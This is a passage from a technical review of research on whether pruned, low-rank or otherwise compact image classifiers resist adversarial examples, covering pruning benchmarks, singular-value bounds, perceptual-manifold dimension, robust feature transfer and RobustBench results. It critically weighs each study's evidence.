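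A few pruned networks became more robust. On SVHN, for example, a ResNet-18's robust accuracy rose from 42.08% to 46.80% after HARP removed filters containing 75% of its parameters. The pruned network had also received further adversarial training, which could explain the gain. Piras and colleagues base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10 because several methods were hard to train on SVHN.

Sparsity may also help adversarial training by limiting overfitting. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that full-size networks have much lower robust accuracy on test images than on training images, and that suitable sparsity narrows this gap. One of its methods, Flying Bird, had the highest robust accuracy in the benchmark among ResNet-18 networks with 90% of the weights removed, at 46.49%. The unpruned networks in the benchmark ranged from 43.50% to 49.48%, so this result shows that sparsity can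 be compatible with robustness, but not that it improves robustness.

The methods again looked better under weaker attacks. Three of the original papers reported 47% to 49% robust accuracy under PGD for ResNet-18 at similar sparsity, while AutoAttack gave about 43% for all three. Complicated rules for selecting which weights to remove also mattered less than their designers had hoped. Removing the smallest weights, with a quickly computed formula for how many to remove from each layer, left 36.98% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity, and five of the ten specialised methods did worse.

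Nearly all of these methods begin with adversarial training, so the benchmark measures how much robustness remains after pruning. It doesn't test whether pruning alone would make an ordinary network robust.

### How concentrated weights amplify an attack

Barsbey and colleagues trace the fragility of compressed networks to the few dominant parts that make a layer easy to compress.

They define this dominance for any list of numbers θ. Let θ_k be the same list with everything except its k largest entries set to zero. The list is (q, k, ε)-compressible if

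$$\frac{\|\theta - \theta_k\|_q}{\|\theta\|_q} \le \varepsilon$$

For (10, 2, 1, 1), with k = 2 and q = 1, the two smallest entries account for 2/14 of the total, so ε is 0.14. The list (6, 6, 1, 1) has the same ε, but its two largest entries are equal. The spread β measures how far the kth largest entry falls below the largest, as a fraction of the largest. It is 0.8 for the first list and 0 for the second.

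Barsbey and colleagues apply the definition in two ways. For neuron compressibility, the list contains the sum of absolute weights in each row of the weight matrix, with one row per unit. For spectral compressibility, the list contains the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions.

Two matrices show what unequal singular values do:

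$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrices A and B have the same Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, which is √2. A stretches both directions equally, while B stretches the first and shrinks the second. If an image is at (0, 1) and a perturbation is (0.2, 0), the perturbation is 20% as long as the image after A. After B, the image has shrunk to (0, 0.2) and the perturbation has grown to (0.28, 0), so the perturbation is 40% longer than the image.

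If the next step adds the two outputs and classifies by the sign of the sum, the image at (0, 1) is 0.71 from the decision boundary with A but only 0.14 with B. An image at (1, 0) is 0.71 away with A and 0.99 with B, so B makes this image more robust. Unequal stretching does harm when the evidence for the class lies in a direction that the matrix stretches less. If only the first coordinate mattered for the class, B would be the better matrix, and the compression argument relies on this case. A later layer can also offset the harm by multiplying the second output by seven.

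For an h-by-h matrix, Barsbey and colleagues bound the largest stretch by

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\|W\|_F$$

where ε and β describe the singular values and ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Separating structure from scale in this way deals with the problem in the argument by Guo and colleagues. With k = 1, the bound is 1 for A, which is exact, and 1.75 for B, where the true value is 1.4.

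An upper bound can't prove that compression does harm, and this one is often loose. If ten of 400 singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the bound is twice the Frobenius norm, although the largest stretch never exceeds the Frobenius norm. A lower bound in the paper's appendix supports the claim better. For a fixed Frobenius norm, stretching fewer directions means stretching some of them more. The lower bound shows that the largest stretch in this example is at least 0.32 times the Frobenius norm, compared with 0.05 times if all 400 singular values were equal.

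In a deep network, the amplification builds up only if the output direction that one layer stretches most matches an input direction that the next layer also stretches. Barsbey and colleagues therefore multiply the bounds for the layers and correct the product for the layers' alignment. In small networks that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, the corrected product correlated with the increase in loss under attack at 0.947, though it was about ten times too large.

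### Testing the mechanism

To separate concentration from scale, Barsbey and colleagues trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 400 units, penalised the sum of the singular values, and reset the Frobenius norm after every training step. A stronger penalty concentrated the singular values and sharply reduced robust accuracy. As predicted, adversarial perturbations also pointed more towards the directions with the largest singular values and moved the representation further relative to its length. In one example from a similar network, PGD converged on the strongest direction within six steps, while an attack without access to gradients took about 200.

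They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with a network of four hidden layers. One version used low-rank factorisation, and another used group lasso, a penalty that pushes whole rows of weights towards zero. They fixed the Frobenius norm in both versions, and both became less robust as they became more compressible. For ResNet-18, they kept ordinary weight decay and used a version of group lasso that ignores overall scale. The main attack was AutoPGD, the self-tuning PGD from AutoAttack. The attack budget for adversarially trained networks was 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in ℓ2 norm. For other networks it was a quarter of that, because larger budgets left them with almost no accuracy to compare. Other attacks on ResNet-18, including the full AutoAttack, gave the same pattern.

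Most of these results appear only in graphs, but the paper gives numbers for two pretrained transformers fine-tuned with group lasso. The ℓ∞ budget was 2/255.

| Penalty | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10: clean | Robust | Swin transformer, SVHN: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
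| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin transformer lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 30 points of robust accuracy. This is strong evidence against step 3 for this kind of compression, because robustness fell while the information needed for the task remained.

However, the penalty only made these networks easier to prune, and they were not pruned before the attack. In a separate test, Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. The network trained to be compressible kept more of its accuracy under heavy pruning than the ordinary one. But at every level of pruning, it was less accurate than the unpruned ordinary network, both with and without an attack.

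Adversarial training made all the networks more robust, but the compressible ones were still less robust than the others. The weakness also carried over when a ResNet-18 learned compressible features on CIFAR-100 and only a new linear classifier was trained for CIFAR-10, so it was in the features and not just in the original classifier.

Concentrating the weights also made networks vulnerable to universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many images. Raising the Frobenius norm without concentrating the weights made ordinary attacks more effective, but not universal ones. This fits the proposed mechanism, since an attacker can use a direction that a layer always stretches, whatever the image. Conversely, training against universal perturbations made the dominant parts of the network more equal.

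Some results support Guo and colleagues. In ResNet-18, weak group lasso slightly increased robustness, but stronger penalties reduced it. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the increase to smaller weights overall, a benefit eventually outweighed by the harm from concentrating the weights. Penalising individual weights also offset part of the damage from dominant rows under ℓ∞ attacks. As with the sparse components of Steunou and colleagues, a row of fixed Euclidean length usually has a smaller sum of absolute weights when it uses fewer inputs, so an ℓ∞ attacker can't change its unit's output as much. Removing single weights can therefore have the opposite effect on robustness from removing whole neurons.

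Barsbey and colleagues tried three remedies based on this mechanism. They pruned each layer until it reached the same ε, rather than removing the same share of every layer. They penalised differences among the norms of each layer's largest filters, which lowers the spread. Finally, they penalised alignment between the strong directions of neighbouring layers. All three helped compressed or compressible networks stay robust, but the researchers doubt that such measures can remove the danger completely. They also found that HARP and another robust pruning method keep the largest stretches smaller than ordinary pruning does, although neither was designed to.

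### Low rank with balanced singular values

If unequal singular values cause the fragility, a low-rank layer with nearly equal ones should avoid it. In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Zangrando and colleagues (2023) fixed the rank in advance and kept the singular values within a narrow range during training. In *Lipschitz constant meets condition number*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the concern to pruning individual weights. Barsbey and colleagues report that Feng and Lin's group found moderate sparsity can help, but too much makes the weight matrices ill-conditioned, meaning that some singular values are far larger than others. This would explain the rise and fall that Guo and colleagues saw.

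Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, developed a version that also chooses the rank. Each layer has the form USVᵀ, and the columns of U and V stay perpendicular and of length 1, so the small matrix S determines all the stretching. Training repeatedly adds new directions, adjusts S, and drops the directions with the smallest singular values. A penalty keeps the rest balanced:

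$$R(S) = \left\|S^\top S - \frac{\|S\|_F^2}{r}\, I\right\|_F$$

I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when all r singular values are equal. It is also zero for the matrix A above, and 1.36 for B.

They aim to lower the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It is 1 for A and 7 for B. In one layer of VGG-16, the condition number was 1.97 after ordinary training and 3.38 after low-rank training without the penalty.

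The table gives their results for VGG-16 under a one-step attack. UCM is a set of 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 classes.

| Data | Network | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Attack size 0.1 | Attack size 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | Full size | 0% | 94.40% | 76.40% | 54.96% |
| UCM | Low rank | 95.30% | 93.92% | 72.41% | 43.39% |
| UCM | Low rank, balanced | 95.84% | 94.61% | 78.68% | 53.30% |
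| UCM | Full size, balanced | 0% | 92.51% | 86.32% | 68.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | Full size | 0% | 89.82% | 63.78% | 34.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low rank | 94.37% | 89.23% | 59.55% | 28.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low rank, balanced | 94.18% | 89.49% | 62.08% | 32.77% |

Low-rank training alone made the networks easier to fool, as Barsbey and colleagues would predict. Balancing the singular values restored most or all of the lost robustness, even with about 94% to 96% of the parameters removed. A vision transformer was compressed less, by 75% to 88%. Its accuracy under attack was well below that of the full-size version on UCM (69.94% against 89.71% at attack size 0.3) but higher on CIFAR-10 (38.05% against 32.09%).

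Schotthöfer and colleagues also compared their method with others on CIFAR-10, using a one-step attack with a budget of 0.006. Under this attack, the full-size VGG-16 had 53.71% accuracy and their balanced network had 54.15%. A network made with the method of Savostianova and colleagues, with 80% of its parameters removed, had 36.66%, compared with 29.27% for a network pruned by its singular values without such control.

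The attacks were too weak to establish robustness in absolute terms. Schotthöfer and colleagues used one-step attacks and five steps each of two less common attacks, Jitter and Mixup. They did not use standard PGD or AutoAttack. Their "ℓ²" one-step attack actually limits the largest change to any input value, and it changes most values by much less than the limit. This helps explain why an undefended network kept 35% accuracy at an attack size of 0.3.

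The Mixup results are especially doubtful. On CIFAR-10, raising the attack size from 0.025 to 0.75 lowered the balanced VGG-16's accuracy only from 87.62% to 81.26%, while the full-size network's accuracy fell from 71.51% to 16.12%. Such a small drop under a thirtyfold larger attack probably means that the balanced network made the attack fail. Schotthöfer and colleagues suggest that the attack's use of rescaled images may be involved, but they leave the question open.

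Their theory also depends on which directions remain. They bound a network's relative sensitivity by multiplying the condition numbers of its layers, but a low-rank matrix's condition number is calculated from only its nonzero singular values. For example, a matrix that keeps the first of two coordinates and deletes the second has a condition number of 1, the best possible. But it maps the input (0.1, 1) to (0.1, 0), so a perturbation of (−0.1, 0), about a tenth of the input's length, reduces the output to zero. Similar nonzero singular values therefore protect a layer only if its inputs lie mostly in the directions it keeps.

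The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that ordinary low-rank training reduces robustness, and both attribute this to unequal stretching. Dividing a fixed Frobenius norm equally among fewer directions still increases the largest stretch, so the bound of Barsbey and colleagues gets worse even for a balanced layer. But equal stretching amplifies the image along with the perturbation, so it does not necessarily bring the decision boundary closer. Balancing does not remove every weakness of a small layer, because features can still interfere when they share too few dimensions.

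The fourth row of the table matters most for the compression argument. At the best of six penalty strengths, the full-size network with the same penalty reached 86.32% accuracy at attack size 0.1, compared with 78.68% for the balanced low-rank network. How much the penalty reduced clean accuracy is unclear, because the paper gives the unpenalised network's clean accuracy as 94.40% in one place and 92.40% in another. The attack was weak, but it was the same for both networks. In this comparison, balancing the singular values improved robustness, and removing parameters reversed part of that gain.

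## Comparisons among networks of differing robustness

Most of the experiments so far imposed some form of compactness and then measured robustness. Other researchers compare networks that already differ in robustness and ask whether the robust ones are more compact. A correlation between the two can't show that compactness caused the robustness. Nearly all robust networks are robust because of adversarial training, which may make them compact as a side effect. The most robust ones also tend to be larger and to have been trained on more images.

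### The images that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class c. For images with D pixel values between 0 and 1, this set is

$$\left\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\right\}$$

where p(c|x) is the probability that the network gives to the class. They call it the network's perceptual manifold. For an ordinary network, the images they found in the "cat" set look like static to a person. They sampled the set as follows:

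1. Start from random noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Change the image in the direction that most increases the logarithm of p(c|x), and clip the pixel values back to the allowed range.
3. Repeat until p(c|x) exceeds 0.9.

They then calculated the participation ratio of the samples, a measure of effective dimension. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances along the samples' principal components, it is

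$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by robust accuracy. The ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, though they show this trend only in a graph and give no correlation coefficient. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary WideResNet with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. On ImageNet, with a confidence threshold of 0.8, more robust networks also had lower ratios. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

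Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set which fills nearly all of image space comes close to every image, so an attacker never has to change an image much. They illustrate this with a flat ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. The squared distance between two random points in the cube averages 1/6 per coordinate. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so its squared distance from a random point averages at least (D − d)/6. For CIFAR-10, this lower bound is about 510 when d is 10. They report a squared distance of about 50 for full-dimensional ellipsoids with about the same volume as an ordinary network's set.

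They conclude that networks can't become robust unless these sets shrink to roughly the dimension of human concepts. One of their networks makes this doubtful, at least for moderate robustness. It had 43.21% robust accuracy, yet its ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

### The influence of the noise and the threshold

The starting noise itself has a high participation ratio. A million unaltered noise images of CIFAR-10 size, the largest sample Salvatore and colleagues used, would have a ratio of about 3,063. The ordinary network's ratio of 3,060 is what one would expect if the sampling hardly changed the noise. Salvatore and colleagues also found that the distance from the noise to the set approached zero for the networks with the highest ratios, which is consistent with this.

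A high ratio thus mainly means that a tiny change can make the network confidently classify noise as, say, a cat. This is a form of adversarial vulnerability, so the ratio's correlation with robust accuracy is less surprising than it first seems. For CLIP, a network that matches images to text, the ratio was above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters, which supports this reading.

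The set technically has the same dimension, 3,072, for every network. The probability p(c|x) changes continuously with the pixel values, so if it exceeds 0.9 for one image, it also exceeds 0.9 for all images close enough to that one, whichever pixels change. The set therefore extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions. The participation ratio describes the shape of the sampled part of the set.

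The fixed threshold also complicates the comparison because robust networks tend to be less confident. Salvatore and colleagues note that they typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. To meet the threshold, a sample therefore needs a much higher probability than a robust network usually gives a photograph. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 requires a gap of 2.2 between the class scores. Doubling all the scores would leave every classification unchanged, but images with an original gap of only 1.1 would then meet the threshold. Differences in confidence could therefore explain some of the correlation, and setting the threshold relative to each network's confidence on photographs would help to rule this out.

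Salvatore and colleagues checked whether starting from noise was misleading. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two were strongly correlated across networks. But these distances are much longer than the attacks that matter for robust accuracy. The largest average squared distances were about 600, equivalent to a change of length 24.5, while the longest change within the usual budget of 8/255 has a length of 1.74. The best networks still misclassify more than a quarter of test images under attacks within that budget. An attacker only needs some wrong class to score highest, not 90% confidence in a chosen class.

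### A smaller code can accept more images

The participation ratio here describes sets of images and doesn't depend directly on the size of the feature layer, so finding low-dimensional sets isn't in itself evidence for small representations. In the simplest case, where the features are a linear function of the image, having fewer features makes the set of images that share the same features higher-dimensional. If a linear map turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into k features, at least 3,072 − k independent changes to the image leave all the features as they were. That is at least 2,560 changes with 512 features and at least 3,070 with two.

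The number of ignored directions is also a poor measure of a linear classifier's robustness. In the earlier comparison, the classifier that sums all d coordinates and the one that reads only one both ignore d − 1 directions, but the ℓ2 margin of the first is √d times larger.

Part of this reasoning applies to nonlinear networks. Near any image, a network is almost linear, so a layer of 512 units still doesn't respond to small changes in at least 2,560 independent directions. But these directions vary from image to image. Following them traces out a curved surface that may stay within a small part of image space, so a narrow layer doesn't guarantee a large confident set.

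Suppose that photographs of cats lie near a ten-dimensional surface, and that a single unit computes an image's distance from that surface. If the network is confident only when this distance is tiny, the confident set is a thin layer around the surface, and its participation ratio is about 10. A network with a one-unit representation can therefore have a very small confident set, and a network with a wide layer can have a very large one, as the ordinary WideResNet shows. The size of the set depends on the function that the earlier layers compute.

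The unit in this example has to respond to changes in every direction that leads away from the surface. A network with a low-dimensional set loses confidence when an image stops resembling its class, which requires information about a great many directions. Such a network would also avoid many of the invariance errors that people notice. But its output also has to remain stable under small changes in all directions around each photograph. Deleting a direction from the input provides this stability in that direction, but also prevents the network from detecting large changes there.

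### What robust features retain

Direct measurements of the feature layer are closer to the original proposal. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s, whose layers have the same width. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they changed one photograph until its representation was close to that of a second. The result often still looked like the first photograph when they used an ordinary network, but resembled the second when they used a robust one.

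Engstrom and colleagues also limited the ℓ2 size of the change. A small change was enough to match the target's representation in the ordinary network, but a close match in the robust network required a change much larger than the maximum used in training. The robust network's reconstructions still worked for photographs of classes it had never seen, and even for structured random patterns. Robust features therefore retain much visible content that the training labels don't require. They judged the likeness by eye, but Harrington and Deza later reached a similar result with human observers.

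This is awkward for the idea that robust networks keep less information. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, tried to resolve the conflict by counting only the information that survives a little noise. They start from Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity mentioned earlier with the bottleneck methods. If S(x) is its matrix for the representation z at image x, and λ_max the largest eigenvalue of that matrix, then for a small change δ of length ε

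$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(z \mid x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\right) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\left(S(x)\right)$$

Adversarial training penalises a network's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction. Training with random noise of the same size penalises the average sensitivity over all directions, which is a much weaker penalty. If a network responds to only one of 3,072 directions, its average sensitivity is 1/3,072 of its largest.

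Their "effective information" is what remains about the image after one adds as much noise to the network's weights as the task tolerates. It can fall even when the representation loses nothing. For example, an exact copy of the image and a copy at half strength both allow perfect reconstruction without noise, but when the same small amount of noise is added to each, the half-strength copy carries one bit less per pixel value.

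The argument is plausible but incomplete. Adversarial training limits the largest eigenvalue, but effective information depends on the product of all the eigenvalues, and the others could grow. Terzi and colleagues measured the information in the weights of a ResNet-18 and found that it fell as the training budget rose. Their evidence about the features consists only of the derivation and some reconstructed images.

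Their transfer experiments give a clearer idea of what robust features contain. They trained new classifiers on the features of already trained ResNet-50s, for tasks the networks had not learned.

| Original training | New task | Accuracy with robust features | Accuracy with ordinary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 44.92% | 35.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 58.34% | 36.60% |
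| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.47% | 80.18% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 84.72% |
| ImageNet | Bird species | 35.91% | 53.58% |
| ImageNet | Dog breeds | 66.25% | 88.39% |

Robust features did better on tasks unlike the original one and worse on tasks that depend on fine distinctions ImageNet already teaches. Adversarial training had therefore reduced some useful detail while keeping broad content that the original labels didn't need. An information bottleneck should remove that extra content, and the low-rank penalty of Sanyal and colleagues seemed to remove some of it.

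### Principal components under attack

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) tested how many principal components of the feature layer a robust CIFAR-10 network needs. They computed the components from clean images, projected each representation onto the first K, and passed the result to the network's existing classifier. As K increased, clean accuracy gradually returned to its original level, while accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell.

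The later components therefore seem to carry more of the attack than of the evidence for the correct class, as expected from step 3. However, Huang and colleagues describe projecting the features of attacked images, not attacking the projected network. An attacker who knew about the projection could target the remaining components. Singh and colleagues did attack their projected networks, and the gain after adversarial training was small.

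Huang and colleagues also compared four ways of adversarially training a WideResNet-28-10, which has 640 units in its feature layer. Some added images generated by a diffusion model. Others also trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features.

| Addition to adversarial training | Components needed for 99% of clean accuracy | Components at the highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
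| None | 14 | 9 |
| Imitating diffusion features | 42 | 22 |
| Synthetic images | 11 | 11 |
| Both | 15 | 23 |

Both additions made networks more robust, but they had opposite effects on the number of components needed for clean accuracy, so a network can become more robust while spreading its information over more directions. Without synthetic images, imitation raised the robust accuracy of a slightly deeper WideResNet from 55.27% to 57.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. With 20 million synthetic images, it raised the robust accuracy of the WideResNet-28-10 from 67.31% to 67.86%.

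The kind of feature seems to matter more than the number. With a million synthetic images, training a network to imitate the diffusion model's features raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%, while imitating a classifier trained on similarly noisy images lowered it to 62.62%. Imitating diffusion features also made the network's own features easier for sparse autoencoders to reconstruct, so a lower effective dimension can't be the only reason robust networks' features are easier to reconstruct.

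All four networks are compact in that they use only a small part of the 640 available dimensions, but ordinary networks are compact in this sense too. Sanyal and colleagues found an effective dimension of about ten in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that was easy to fool. The large difference that Salvatore and colleagues found in image space therefore has no clear counterpart in the feature layer.

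### How far attacks move the features

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured how far an attack moves an image's representation, relative to the typical distance between clean images. They trained 48 small MNIST networks, 45 of them adversarially, with three kinds of one-step attack and five budgets. They also checked how often an attacked image's ten nearest clean neighbours included its own clean version.

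The defences appeared to rank in opposite orders on accuracy and geometry. Networks trained against the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy under their own attack. But at the three largest attack budgets, their representations moved furthest when averaged over all attacks, by up to 0.233 of the typical distance. At the largest budget, only 30% of attacked images still had their clean version among their nearest neighbours.

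Most of this conflict probably comes from testing each network on a different attack. The ℓ∞ attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so it changes one pixel value by the full budget and most others by less. The sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues changes every value by the full budget. At the same nominal size, the sign attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23.2 points and the ℓ∞ attack by only 5.5.

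When all the networks face the sign attack at the largest budget, accuracy and geometry agree:

| Training | Accuracy lost, in points | Relative movement of features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| Against the ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| Against the sign attack | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Ismalej and colleagues are right that the two measures aren't interchangeable. Their networks have 64 units before a ten-class classifier, so movement in at least 55 directions has no effect on the predicted class. However, their main results come from a three-dimensional summary of those units, and they used one-step attacks on MNIST, which are a weak test. The larger limitation for the compression argument is that they measured the features' movement and not their dimension. Their results fit the view that robust networks have more stable features, but stable features can have many dimensions or few.

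### The most robust networks in 2026

In April 2026, the best entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy. It is a very large WideResNet, adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same list. Huang and colleagues note that all competitive entries rely on adversarial training. The leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness (such as randomised smoothing) or an optimisation loop at test time.

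Larger networks were also more robust when the amount of data was the same. Three entries from one earlier paper all used 100 million synthetic images. Robust accuracy was 58.50% for a ResNet-18, 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16. Their feature layers have 512, 640 and 1,024 units, so the more robust networks had both wider feature layers and more weights. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences, but it doesn't support narrowing the feature layer.

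One compact method, MeanSparse, ranks near the top of RobustBench. It takes a network that has already been adversarially trained and makes its features sparser around their mean values. For both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the method's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and under an adaptive attack that approximates the gradient of the sparsifying step.

| Original network | Original robust accuracy | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
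|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best entry | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller WideResNet | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, best entry | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seemed to add one to two points each time, but the adaptive attack removed the whole gain, so even AutoAttack can overstate the benefit of compact features. Other compact defences rank far lower. The network from *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, which confines each class's features to a separate region, has 0.28% robust accuracy, and a k-winners-take-all network has 7.40%. The best pruned network, made with HYDRA, has 57.14%.

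On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues report 76.30% clean accuracy and 56.42% robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network. They measured the robust accuracy themselves with AutoAttack, and it is not a leaderboard record. Starting from pretrained weights, the network reached 49.40% robust accuracy with adversarial training alone. Adding four million synthetic images raised this to 54.34%, and training the network to imitate diffusion features raised it to 56.42%.

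Earlier gains on ImageNet had similar sources. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) points to larger networks, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes to the architecture and training scheme made a significant difference.
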